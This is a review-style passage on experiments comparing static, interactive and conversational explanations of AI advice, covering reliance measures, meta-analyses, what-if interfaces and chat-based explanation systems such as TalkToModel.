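# Experiments comparing interactive and conversational explanations with static explanations

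## What the experiments compare and what they measure

An AI system that advises a person on a decision can also explain its advice. A static explanation is a fixed text or graphic that the user can read but not change or question. An interactive explanation changes its content or display in response to the user's actions, and a conversational explanation is an interactive one that takes the form of questions and answers. To compare these forms, researchers run controlled experiments in which they randomly assign people to groups and give each group a different explanation of the same advice. They measure how accurately the groups decide, how readily they follow right and wrong advice, how well they understand the model, and how much time and effort they spend. These experiments are part of a wider field called explainable AI, or XAI.

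### One loan decision, explained three ways

Suppose a loan officer has to judge whether an applicant is creditworthy from eleven items, including income, loan size and whether the applicant has a credit history. A machine-learning model advises refusal. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) uses a task much like this one, in which three officers could receive three quite different explanations of the same advice.

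The first officer gets a fixed chart with one bar per item. A long bar for the missing credit history points towards refusal, and a short bar for income points towards approval. The chart shows feature attributions, which are scores for how much each input pushed the model towards its prediction. The experiments repeatedly use two methods for computing these scores, LIME and SHAP. LIME fits a simple model that approximates how the complicated model behaves on cases close to this one. SHAP applies a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, so that the scores add up to the difference between this applicant's prediction and the model's average prediction.

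The second officer gets a screen with adjustable inputs. When the officer lowers the loan by a fifth, the model computes a new prediction. If the advice changes to approval, the officer has found a counterfactual explanation, a small change to the input that would have changed the prediction. Software can also search for the smallest such change and print it as a sentence. The counterfactual is then static, so the same kind of explanation can be delivered in either form.

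The third officer uses a chat window to ask why the model recommends refusal and then how a smaller loan would change the recommendation. Some systems offer a menu of questions, while others let the officer type freely and use a language model to write the reply, which may well include the first officer's bar chart. An explanation dashboard falls between the adjustable screen and the chat. It is a graphical screen where the user opens different explanations on demand, so it is interactive but not conversational. A chat that offers five explanations differs from a single chart in both format and available content, so some experimenters insist on information parity, meaning that every group can get the same content.

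In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) groups explanations by the question a user would ask the model. The table below applies this grouping to the loan, with invented details.

| The officer's question | Kind of explanation | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why refuse? | Feature attribution | The missing credit history counted most |
| What would have to change? | Counterfactual | A loan one fifth smaller would lead to approval |
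| What is enough to settle it? | Anchor, an if-then rule | Without a credit history, the model refuses almost whatever the other items are |
| Which cases are similar? | Example-based | Three earlier applicants with similar files, and the model's prediction for each |
| How does income matter in general? | Global plot | A curve of predicted creditworthiness against income |

### Why researchers expected interaction to help

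The case for interactive explanations is based on how people explain things to each other. According to Haag's summary, Tim Miller argued in 2019 that a good explanation depends on the social and cognitive processes that carry knowledge from one party to the other. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo also treats explanation as part of an exchange between people. On this view, a fixed chart is an incomplete explanation because readers can't indicate which part they didn't understand.

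People also want to know different things. One officer may suspect that the model overrates credit history, while another must tell the applicant what to do next. He et al. work from a bank of such questions, which covers how the model behaves overall, why it made this prediction and not another, what would change the prediction, what would leave it unchanged, and what would happen if some input were different. No single explanation method answers all of them. Putting every answer on one page makes the explanation complete but harder to take in. A dashboard reduces this problem by opening one explanation at a time, but users must know which tab to open. People without a technical background often cannot tell which method answers their question, and a conversation could guide them to it.

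Psychologists have found that more information, even relevant information, does not reliably lead to better decisions, as Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues point out in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020). People may also take the presence of an explanation as a sign that a system is competent, and follow its advice more often whether or not the advice is right. An interactive explanation supplies more information and perhaps a stronger impression of competence, so it could improve judgement or simply increase agreement with the advice. Telling these effects apart requires careful experimental design and choice of measures.

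### Deciding twice

Most recent experiments use a two-stage design. The participant first decides alone, then sees the AI's advice with or without an explanation, and may revise the decision. Raees and Papangelis (2026) found this sequence in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. The design comes from psychological research on how people take advice from other people, where the decision-maker is called the "judge" and the source of advice the "advisor".

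*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the main reason for asking participants for an answer both before and after they see the advice. If a researcher has only the final answer and it matches correct advice, the researcher cannot tell whether the advice changed the participant's mind or the participant would have given that answer anyway. On a yes-or-no question, the first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Schemmer and colleagues set aside the four in which the first answer and the advice agree, because these don't show whether the participant relied on the advice or on their own judgment. In the other four, the participant was either wrong at first and did or did not switch to correct advice, or right at first and did or did not switch to wrong advice.

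Researchers compute the following quantities from these records.

- Accuracy = correct final decisions ÷ all decisions
- Agreement = final decisions that match the advice ÷ all decisions
- Switching = changes to the AI's answer ÷ cases in which the first answer differed from the advice
- Over-reliance = final decisions that match wrong advice ÷ cases with wrong advice
- RAIR (relative AI reliance) = switches to the AI's answer ÷ cases in which the user was first wrong and the AI right
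- RSR (relative self-reliance) = first answers kept ÷ cases in which the user was first right and the AI wrong

Papers define these measures differently. Some researchers, for example, divide switches by all decisions. Definitions of over-reliance vary the most. The broad definition in the list includes cases in which the user and the AI independently made the same mistake, whereas Schemmer and colleagues count only cases in which wrong advice led the user to abandon a right answer. Agreement and switching are common measures, each reported in eight of the 22 studies, but Raees and Papangelis point out that neither accounts for whether the advice was right.

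Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. It requires discrimination, the ability to tell right advice from wrong, which is a different thing from a general tendency to agree. RAIR and RSR together give a simple measure of it. RAIR is the rate at which users switch when switching helps, and 1 − RSR is the rate at which they switch when it hurts. The difference between the two is

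discrimination = RAIR + RSR − 1.

A perfect user scores one, and a user who switches equally often in both situations scores zero, whether they switch always, never or at random.

### Ten cases worked through

Suppose a user and an AI each judge ten yes-or-no cases. The AI is right on seven, and the user's first answer is also right on four of those. The AI is wrong on three, and the user's first answer is right on two of those. The user alone therefore scores six out of ten. The user and the AI disagree on five cases. Switching to the AI's answer would help on three of these and hurt on two. Both are wrong on one case.

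| What the user does on disagreement | Accuracy | Agreement | Switching | RAIR | RSR | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always switches | 7/10 | 10/10 | 5/5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Never switches | 6/10 | 5/10 | 0/5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Switches on two of the three cases where it helps, never where it hurts | 8/10 | 7/10 | 2/5 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |

The number of correct decisions in this example is 6 + 3 × RAIR − 2 × (1 − RSR). A user who always agrees with the AI gains three correct decisions and loses two, which raises the total from six to seven. Accuracy can therefore rise through agreement alone, so the same increase after a chat would not show whether the chat had taught the user anything.

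Agreement rates can also make a user who ignores the advice seem able to tell right recommendations from wrong ones. The user who never switches agrees with four of the seven right recommendations (57%) and one of the three wrong ones (33%). This gap reflects only what the user already knew about the cases, and researchers can't subtract it unless they recorded the user's first answers.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, derived the corresponding result for experiments in which the advice appears at once and users make a single decision. Let p be the AI's accuracy and a the share of recommendations that the user follows. A user who cannot tell right advice from wrong has an expected accuracy of

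a × p + (1 − a) × (1 − p).

With an AI that is right 70% of the time, such a user scores 50% when following half of the advice, 66% when following 90% of it, and at most 70% when following all of it. So a group that beats the AI must have told good advice from bad at least a little, while a group that improves but stays below the AI may not have done so at all. Users can also reach the same accuracy in very different ways. Starting from 50%, one explanation might bring users to 60% by making them follow only 30% of the advice, all of it right. Another might bring them to 60% by making them follow 90% of the advice and reject only advice that was right.

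Schemmer and colleagues asked 199 people to sort hotel reviews into genuine and fake, with advice from a support vector machine, a conventional text classifier. One group saw only the advice, and the other also saw LIME scores as coloured highlights on the words. Explanations raised RAIR from 29.6% to 38.9% (p = 0.05), while RSR fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Schemmer and colleagues concluded that the explanations did more than increase reliance in general, because a general increase would have lowered RSR significantly.

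The result looks more modest in the raw rates. Without explanations, participants switched to right advice 29.6% of the time and to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, so they barely distinguished between the two. With explanations, the rates were 38.9% and 30.6%. This is some improvement, from about 0.01 to 0.08 on the scale above, but it depends on a borderline result for RAIR, and the two groups' final accuracies (53.9% and 56.3%) did not differ significantly. The classifier was right on 86% of reviews in general, but the experimenters chose the sixteen reviews so that it was wrong on half, because measuring RSR requires cases in which the AI errs and the user does not, and an accurate AI produces few of them. With few such cases, one choice can change RSR substantially. In the ten-case example, a single different choice would move it from 1 to 0.5.

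Other explanations have raised RAIR but lowered RSR. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared feature attributions with explanations that contained examples. With examples, RAIR was higher than with attributions alone, by between 0.3% and 32.9%, and RSR was lower than with no explanation, by between 1.0% and 24.6%. These intervals are very wide, but both changes are in the direction of the user in the first row of the table. If only RAIR had been reported, the result would have looked like a success.

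### What the first decision does to the user

Asking people to answer before they see the advice helps with measurement, but it may also change how they behave. Some may anchor on their first answer. Some researchers have proposed the procedure as a way to reduce over-reliance, on the theory that it forces people to think, and a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues supported this proposal.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, found the reverse. About 300 people judged whether university students were on course to graduate, with help from a simulated AI that was wrong in four of fifteen cases. About half made their own decision before seeing the AI's prediction, and the rest saw it immediately. Those who decided first accepted wrong advice more often, with or without an explanation. The reason is unclear. The stakes were imaginary, and the explanations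 came from fixed rules, so they could not reveal real weaknesses in a model. This single experiment does not overturn the earlier finding, but it does mean that levels of over-reliance measured when people decide first may not apply in an office where the advice is on the screen from the start.

Comparing groups within one experiment is safer, but the result can still depend on the design. Spillner and colleagues found that reported trust was higher with explanations than without them in the two-stage version (3.34 against 3.20 on a five-point scale), but lower in the one-stage version (3.09 against 3.25). It also matters who takes part. Of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 used novices and seven simulated the AI.

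### Understanding the model, and feeling that one does

Objective understanding is understanding of the model as a test measures it. The usual test shows the participant new cases and asks what the model will predict:

objective understanding = correct predictions of the model's output ÷ new cases in the test.

The participant has to match the model here, even where the model is wrong, which is a separate skill from deciding well. Some experimenters use a proxy. He et al., for example, compared the three items participants named as most important with the model's SHAP ranking, giving more credit for items near the top. Since participants named the items behind their own decisions, someone who understood the model perfectly but disagreed with it could get a low score.

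Perceived understanding is how well users say they understand the model, normally measured as the average of several questionnaire ratings. Trust questionnaires work the same way, and their results are only weakly related to behaviour. In the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, reported trust had a correlation of only 0.25 with both agreement and switching, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Participants can often agree with an AI simply because their own first guesses match its answers, and they can report high trust for the same reason.

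An explanation that helps people predict a model's output does not necessarily help them make better decisions. Alufaisan and colleagues chose anchor rules because earlier work had shown that people with anchors predicted a model's output on new cases faster and more accurately. They then tested whether anchors also improved people's own judgements. Three hundred participants each judged fifty cases, predicting either whether someone earned a high income or whether a defendant would reoffend. They did this with no AI, with an AI prediction, or with a prediction and an anchor. On the income task, seeing the prediction improved accuracy, but adding an anchor did not significantly improve it further (p = 0.28). On the reoffending task, accuracy did not differ between the three groups. Participants followed correct predictions more often than incorrect ones, so they could tell them apart to some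 extent, but the anchors did not significantly change this. Of the 200 participants who saw predictions, 14 were more accurate than the AI, ten without anchors and four with them.

### What static explanations add to the advice

Two meta-analyses have pooled experiments of this kind. Both report standardised mean differences, which are the difference between two groups' average accuracy divided by the standard deviation of participants' scores. The earlier one, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* by Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), covers studies found in a search up to February 2022, before chat-based language models came into wide use. People given advice and explanations scored 0.59 standard deviations higher than people given no help. Compared with advice alone, the gain was 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.30, which is compatible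 with no effect or a small one in either direction. This second comparison used eleven studies and 999 observations.

Haag's meta-analysis, published in the *Journal of Decision Systems*, drew on 27 articles, compared with nine in the earlier one. The comparison with advice alone covered 7,706 participants and gave a difference of 0.09 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.16. The effect was still small, but the larger sample made it detectable, whereas before it had been uncertain. Participants' accuracy in the experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues had a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, so a difference of 0.09 there would be roughly one percentage point, or one more correct decision in a hundred.

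The true effect may be even smaller. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, considering factors such as how researchers assigned participants to groups and whether they had fixed their analysis in advance. The effect was 0.05 in the studies with low risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those with high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the pooled effect was 0.07 and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.06). Most of the variation between studies came from five unusual comparisons out of 68, and removing them barely changed the average.

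The kind of explanation made no significant difference either, with feature attributions at 0.11, examples at 0.07 and counterfactuals at −0.02. Haag suspects that an explanation's fit with the task matters more than its type, so a counterfactual might suit someone learning how a system works but slow down someone sorting cases quickly. Haag could not test this with the data, which include only classification tasks and only accuracy as an outcome. The data therefore don't show whether explanations improve understanding or save time. Haag also did not select studies by whether users could interact with the explanation.

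Prose explanations have not clearly improved how people use AI advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that natural-language explanations raised the rate of following correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The effect of explanations on following the advice did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice, and the paper cautions against concluding that explanations helped people tell the two apart. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 people who saw only a prediction were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar among those who also read a neutral explanation from a language model, and lower among those who read a persuasive one.

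Explanations can help in some cases even when their average effect is near zero. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analysed two older experiments to examine how much an explanation could add to what people already knew. In one, people had to spot deceptive texts, which they do badly unaided, and all three kinds of explanation improved their decisions. In the other, they judged whether a text was positive or negative. The explanations added little to what readers could already see, and accuracy hardly changed. If this account is right, the value of an explanation depends on what information the particular user lacks, which the designer of a static explanation has to guess in advance.

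## Explanations users can adjust by changing inputs

A what-if interface, like the second loan officer's screen, lets users edit a case with sliders or menus, so the designer doesn't have to guess what they need to know. All other inputs stay the same, so any change in the prediction comes from the edit. After a few edits, users may know which inputs affect the prediction most, which have no effect, and at what values the prediction flips. The main experiments on these interfaces, from 2019 to 2024, tested explanations of fairly simple models, not language models. Several used linear models, which multiply each input by a fixed weight and add up the results.

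### Learning how an admissions model behaves

*Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people without technical training could learn how a model sorts applicants to a master's programme. The team generated 100 student profiles from a public university's published statistics. Two of the researchers labelled each profile on a four-step scale from strong reject to strong accept, and the team trained a linear model on these labels.

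In August 2018, researchers randomly assigned 199 online workers to one of five web pages about a model that makes decisions on applicants. A control group saw only a list of the attributes the model considers. Two groups could change an applicant's fifteen attributes and see how the decision changed. Two others could only scroll through a fixed set of profiles and read the model's decision on each. One group in each pair also saw a bar chart of how the weighted attributes added up to the decision.

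All participants then answered twelve questions about the model. For some, they predicted what it would decide for a given applicant. For others, they chose which of two changes would help more, such as raising a verbal test score from 150 to 165 or raising the quantitative score by the same amount. Most people would guess that better grades help an applicant even without understanding the model, so the researchers hid the names of some attributes and asked what would happen if "Unnamed Attribute 1" went up, which participants could work out only from the model's behaviour.

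| Page | Correct answers out of 12 | Self-rated understanding (1 to 7) | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of attributes only | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| Fixed profiles | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| Fixed profiles and chart | 6.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| Adjustable profile | 6.9 | 5.3 | 10.0 |
| Adjustable profile and chart | 7.5 | 5.4 | 11.9 |

Cheng and colleagues reported that users of the adjustable pages answered about two more questions correctly (p < 0.001). Judging by the group averages, the baseline included the control group. When pages differed only in whether users could adjust the profile, those who could answered 1.8 more questions correctly without the chart and 1.5 more with it. These gains are still clear, and larger than the gain from the chart. Even so, the best group got more than a third of the questions wrong.

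Participants could stay as long as they liked, and those with adjustable profiles spent over four minutes more than those with fixed ones, so the extra time, rather than the sliders themselves, may explain some of their advantage. The recorded time includes using the page to answer the questions, so some participants may have entered the change described in a question and read off the result. That would still show that the tool is useful, but not that they remembered anything about the model afterwards.

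Trust in the algorithm was the same in all five groups. In written comments, some participants said they were uneasy about a machine making the final decision, or that it could not account for exceptional cases. Understanding the algorithm's weights better doesn't address either objection.

Participants in this experiment did not have to decide whether to admit an applicant. The labels came from two researchers' judgement, so no later outcome, such as success on the course, could show that a prediction was wrong. The experiment gives good evidence that adjusting inputs helps people learn what a simple model does, but it does not show whether they would use the model's advice better.

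### More satisfied, but no better at the test

Bove, Aigrain and colleagues (2022), in *Contextualization and Exploration of Local Feature Importance Explanations*, obtained a different result with car insurance. In a behavioural laboratory, eighty people aged 18 to 35 advised a fictional customer, Marianne, who is 43 and shares her car with her 21-year-old daughter. Her price was one model's estimate of how often such a customer would claim, multiplied by another model's estimate of the average cost of a claim. All participants saw a card for each piece of information about Marianne, with a SHAP score for how much it had raised or lowered the price.

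Half of the participants could also explore by re-sorting the cards or opening a page that listed the price at other values of one input. For instance, Marianne's price was about €187, and the page for her car showed that it would fall to €144 with a Citroën Saxo and rise to €237 with a Mercedes. This interaction is more limited than in the admissions experiment, because users could look up the effect of changing one input but not of changing several together. Separately, half of the participants got background information, including an insurance expert's account of why each input affects the price.

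People who could explore were more satisfied, at 4.53 against 4.11 on a six-point scale (p = 0.03), but did no better on a 22-question test, with 14.7 correct answers against 15.1. With forty people in each group, the data are compatible with exploration changing the test score by anything from a drop of about one and a half questions to a rise of a little under one. The background information had larger effects, raising satisfaction by 0.72 points and the test score by 1.15 questions, although the second difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

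Bove and colleagues note that their result is the opposite of the earlier one, and suggest that people expect so little openness from insurers that they welcome any. This could explain the satisfaction scores but not the test scores. The satisfaction result is also only roughly comparable with the earlier one, because the admissions experiment measured trust instead. A likelier reason for the difference is that the tests covered different things. In the insurance test, participants had to say which information the model used, whether an input raised or lowered Marianne's price, and whether it would have the same effect for someone else. The basic cards already showed much of this. In the admissions test, participants had to say what the model would do if an applicant were different, which users can find out directly by changing the profile. If so, adjustable inputs improve understanding when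 people need to know something that the fixed display leaves out.

### Three tasks with advice that could be wrong

Neither experiment tested whether people make better decisions. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) tested this on a much larger scale in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, using three tasks. In the first, participants judged whether a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release, based on US Department of Justice records. In the second, they judged whether a defendant from the COMPAS dataset would reoffend within two years. In the third, they identified a person's profession from a short online biography, choosing between psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher and professor. A linear classifier gave advice in all three tasks.

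The researchers also varied how familiar the cases were to the model. They trained the two recidivism models only on defendants aged at least 25 or 26, and the profession model only on biographies of at least 281 characters. They then tested people on both familiar cases and unfamiliar ones, which involved younger defendants or shorter biographies. They expected the models to do worse on unfamiliar cases and people to notice more of the mistakes. The table gives the accuracy of people without AI help and of the models alone.

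| Task | People, familiar cases | Model, familiar cases | People, unfamiliar cases | Model, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking release terms | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

Each participant went through a short training phase with a few worked examples and then judged twenty new cases, ten familiar and ten unfamiliar. There were six conditions:

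- no AI help in either phase
- static explanations in training, then no help
- static explanations in both phases
- interactive explanations in training, then no help
- interactive explanations in training, then static ones
- interactive explanations in both phases

The static version showed the model's prediction and coloured the inputs that pushed it one way or the other. In the interactive version, users could also change a defendant's details with sliders and menus, or click on words to delete them from a biography, and see the new prediction. Only the interactive version displayed the numerical weights, so the two differed in content as well as form. The team recruited 216 people for each condition, or 1,296 for each task, to have a 95% chance of detecting a small effect.

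Interactive explanations did not improve accuracy in any of the tasks, on familiar or unfamiliar cases. In the two recidivism tasks, accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the six conditions, including the one with no AI. In the profession task, people did better when they had the model's help while judging the new cases, but static help worked as well as interactive help. On familiar cases, every group was less accurate than the model alone. On unfamiliar cases, the gap narrowed, and some groups in the recidivism tasks scored slightly, but not significantly, above the model.

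Interaction did not help people resist wrong advice either. Participants saw the prediction immediately and answered only once, so RAIR and RSR cannot be calculated, but Liu and colleagues recorded how often people agreed with wrong predictions. This rate was not significantly lower with interactive explanations than with static ones in any task. In the release task, it was highest, though not significantly so, among people who had interactive explanations in both phases. On familiar cases, this group agreed with wrong predictions more often than with right ones (p < 0.05), so they were no better than chance at telling when to follow the model.

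In both recidivism tasks, people with interactive explanations throughout were more likely to call the AI's help useful than people with static explanations throughout, but there was no significant difference in the profession task. Liu and colleagues suggest that few people have any experience of predicting reoffending, so the interactive display may have made an unfamiliar task seem easier. *Selective Explanations* (2023) found that users who gave input that shaped their explanations also rated the AI as more useful and felt that they understood it better, but their decisions did not improve and they found the task more demanding.

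The median session took 12 minutes in the interactive conditions and 7 minutes in the others. The 7-minute median includes people who had no AI help and only two training examples, so the extra time compared with static explanations alone is probably somewhat smaller.

An earlier pilot with fifteen students, who talked through their decisions on video calls, suggests how people used this time. Some hardly touched the controls, while others played with them at length. One said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." Another tried the controls on the first few examples to see where the model's answer changed, then felt no further need for them. In response, the researchers added a demonstration video and a counter that reminded participants to use the controls to the version tested in the main experiment.

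### Why changing age or race might do harm

At the end of the recidivism tasks, participants named the three features that had most influenced their decisions. In the release task, participants who had used interactive explanations named age and type of offence more often, and prior convictions less often, than those who had seen only static explanations. In the reoffending task, the interactive group named race and sex more often and the seriousness of the charge less often.

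Liu and colleagues compared these answers with how strongly each feature correlates with what defendants actually did. In the release data, the three strongest correlates were earlier failures to appear in court, prior arrests and prior convictions. People with interactive explanations were less likely to name any of them. The researchers argue that interaction led people to fixate on demographic features and so may have reinforced their existing biases. Someone who overrides the model because of a defendant's age, when the defendant's record is a better guide, will tend to override it in the wrong cases. Interaction could therefore make people feel better informed but less accurate when they disagree with the model.

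The evidence for the last step is weak. In the release task, people who had interactive explanations in both phases were wrong more often when they disagreed with the model than people who had them only in training, but the difference was not significant. The researchers acknowledge that race is also one of the three strongest correlates in the reoffending data, so some participants may have named it because they had learnt something true about the data. People may also not report such influences openly, and most avoided mentioning race in the video calls. In the survey, the form of the explanation did change what people said they had relied on, and in the release task it moved them away from the most informative features.

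The researchers included race and sex in these models to see how people would use these attributes. Liu and colleagues say that a deployed system should leave them out.

### Steering an image classifier

Photographs are harder to edit than tables of numbers. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) let users change attributes of the pictured object through drop-down menus. Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024), in *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look*, let users choose which parts of the picture the model should use, without changing the picture itself.

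One experiment used a classifier that identifies bird species. It finds the fifty most similar photographs in its training set, divides the new picture into a seven-by-seven grid of patches, and compares these with patches in the fifty photographs. The static explanation shows five photographs of the predicted species and links the patches that match best. In the interactive version, called CHM-Corr++, users could also select patches, such as the beak and body without the background, and get a new prediction with new matching photographs. In one example, the model first classified a cardinal as a summer tanager, then classified it correctly after the user added the beak. Participants then had to accept or reject the original prediction.

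Eighteen people took part, mostly master's and doctoral students in machine learning, and made 1,400 decisions in total. The model was right on half of the pictures. Participants with the interactive version steered it about twice per picture on average.

| | Static explanation | Interactive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| All pictures | 72.68% correct | 73.57% correct |
| Model's original prediction right | 85.21% | 86.79% |
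| Model's original prediction wrong | 60.13% | 59.39% |

The overall difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.749). However, the experiment was small, and the spread of scores is consistent with a true effect anywhere from about five points worse to six points better. In both versions, people accepted about 40% of the wrong predictions. These participants knew far more about machine learning than the online workers in the other experiments, so a lack of technical knowledge is unlikely to be the main reason interaction did not help.

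Nguyen and colleagues also divided the interactive decisions by what happened when users steered the model. Converted into the share of cases in which users accepted the original prediction, their figures look like this:

| Original prediction | Prediction after steering | Users who accepted the original |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Stayed the same | 91% |
| Right | Changed to a wrong species | 75% |
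| Wrong | Stayed the same | 47% |
| Wrong | Changed to another wrong species | 38% |
| Wrong | Changed to the right species | 35% |

Users seem to have treated a steady prediction as a sign that it was right. When the prediction stayed the same, they accepted it more often, by 16 percentage points if it was right and by 9 to 12 points if it was wrong. The extra wrong predictions they accepted cancel much of the benefit of accepting more right ones. Some of this pattern may come from the pictures, since an easily recognised bird would make both the prediction steady and the user confident.

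The researchers offer two reasons for the result. First, most of the birds were large and well centred, so the model usually focused on the right part of the image already. Second, users can't correct a prediction by choosing different patches if the right species is not among the fifty candidates. For one chipping sparrow, the prediction changed from Baird's sparrow to clay-colored, vesper and savannah sparrow, but never to chipping sparrow.

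### Knowing the model and knowing when it is wrong

Adjustable inputs helped people predict a model in the admissions experiment, but did not help them decide in the recidivism, profession and bird experiments. The tasks and participants differed, so no single experiment shows the same people gaining in understanding and not in judgement. There is, however, a theoretical reason to expect it. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, separate three things that a person might know about a case x:

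- f(x) = the true answer
- g(x) = the model's prediction
- z(x) = 1 if the prediction is wrong, that is, if f(x) ≠ g(x), and 0 if it is right

A quiz like the one on admissions measures how well people know what the model will predict. To decide well, they need to know the correct answer, and to reject bad advice, they need to know when the model is wrong. On a yes-or-no question with the prediction on the screen, knowing whether the model is wrong is the same as knowing the correct answer, because if the prediction is wrong, the other answer must be right.

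When a user moves a slider, the case changes from x to x′, and the screen shows g(x′). A user who tries fifty settings sees fifty values of g but none of f. In the release data, the researchers protected privacy by keeping only defendants who shared all seven recorded features with at least two others. Suppose that one of three defendants with identical features missed a court date and the other two did not. The prediction would be the same for all three, and would change in the same way whenever a slider moved. It would be wrong for at least one of them, and the user could not tell which from the screen.

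Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this point. Once the case and the model are fixed, an explanation computed from the model is fixed too, so it adds no information about the true answer. Such an explanation can help people predict the model's output when that output is hidden. When people can already see the prediction, the explanation can help them judge whether it is true only if they know something about the task. The proof assumes that the prediction is already the best that anyone could extract from the model. Chen and colleagues give the example of an alien who sorts news articles by topic without understanding human language. If the explanation highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the model connects this string of symbols with the sports category, but cannot tell whether the connection is correct.

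People usually know something about the task, so an explanation can help them find errors. A loan officer who discovers that the prediction depends on an irrelevant item, or that an item pushes it in an implausible direction, has a reason to doubt it. Software developers can use explanations to find faults in a model because they often know the right answers for their test cases. In experiments with a simulated AI, Chen and colleagues found that people agreed with predictions more often when disguised features kept them from applying what they knew. People also agreed more often when the explanation matched their intuitions.

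Intuitions can be wrong, though, and then an explanation may lead people to reject good advice. The release model treated a violent offence as a sign that the defendant would keep to the terms, but one student in the pilot thought it should be the other way round. Liu and colleagues suggest that people facing serious charges may behave more carefully because they have more to lose. A user who doesn't think of this will wrongly conclude that the model has made a mistake. Revealing more of a model's workings gives users more chances to object, and valid objections won't necessarily outnumber mistaken ones.

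Sliders do help users spot less certain predictions. If a tiny change to an input flips the prediction, the case was a close call, and models tend to be wrong more often on close calls. But users still need some knowledge of their own to choose a better answer, and the participants knew little about recidivism.

Users can also mistake a change in the prediction for a change in the world. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) quotes an expert who would adjust a patient's drugs and doses on the screen to see how this affects blood pressure. The screen shows how the prediction changes, which matches the effect of the treatment only if the model has learnt what the drugs cause, not just which patients tend to receive them. The paper warns that real features change together. Heart rate often rises with blood pressure, so a user who moves only one slider may get a prediction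 for a patient unlike any in the data.

More controls over the same model would not remove these limits, because users also need to know how its predictions compare with the truth. Chen and colleagues propose reporting how often the model has been right in similar cases, such as when a particular word counted heavily towards its prediction. Liu and colleagues suggest showing how closely a case resembles the training data, which would have shown their participants that the data contained no defendant that young.

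## Asking prepared or typed questions about a model

Users who can only adjust a model's inputs are limited to what-if questions. With a system that takes questions in words, they can also ask which inputs mattered most or which kinds of cases the model tends to get wrong. Since 2021, researchers have compared such systems with written reports, dashboards and one another. Most measured how well people could answer questions about the model, or how they rated the system, rather than whether they made better decisions.

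### From a question to an explanation

TalkToModel, a chat system for questions about machine-learning models, illustrates the steps involved. Slack, Krishna and colleagues described it in a 2022 preprint, *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in 2023. Suppose a nurse examining a model that predicts diabetes asks how its predictions for patients over 30 would change if their body mass index (BMI) rose by 10.

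1. A small language model called T5 translates the question into commands: select the patients over 30, predict, add 10 to each BMI, predict again.
2. The program runs these commands on the diabetes model and its data.
3. The program puts the results into a ready-made sentence. Here, the share of patients whom the model expects to have diabetes rises from 53.2% to 69.9%.

If the nurse then asks about "those people", another command retrieves the last selection.

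When a user asks why the model made a prediction, the program also has to choose a method, because LIME and SHAP can give different scores for the same case. TalkToModel runs SHAP and several versions of LIME, then tests each ranking by disturbing the inputs at the top of it. If those inputs really matter, the prediction should move a lot. For a case x and a model f, the test computes

average of |f(x) − f(x + random noise on the top k inputs)|

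and adds up the results for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, up to half the number of inputs. The user gets the explanation with the highest total.

Translating questions into commands is the weak point. Slack and colleagues trained T5 to do this on tens of thousands of pairs of questions and commands generated from templates. On test questions about the diabetes model, the largest version they tried produced exactly the right commands 77% of the time. This fell to 51% when a question needed a combination of commands missing from the training data.

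Designers can avoid such errors by offering a fixed list of questions and linking each one to a method, but then users can't ask anything else. Newer systems use a general-purpose language model for the translation. He et al. tested both a scripted chat and one with a language model. *SIMXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model eleven functions, including one that explains a prediction and one that finds a change that would reverse it. The language model determines whether a question needs a function, selects one, and fills in details, such as which patient the user means, from the question or the earlier conversation. It prompts the user for any missing details. The program then runs the function, and the language model puts the result into words.

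The function does the calculation, so the language model doesn't have to make up numbers, but it can still misreport them. In a test with 71 questions, 6% to 9% of replies did not faithfully convey what the function had returned. TalkToModel's ready-made sentences avoid this problem but make its answers stiffer.

### Choosing questions or reading all the answers

*Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people learn more about a model by choosing questions than by reading a report with all the answers. The experiment took place in April 2023 with 200 online participants from Britain and the United States. The model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year from a few facts such as age, occupation and investment outcome.

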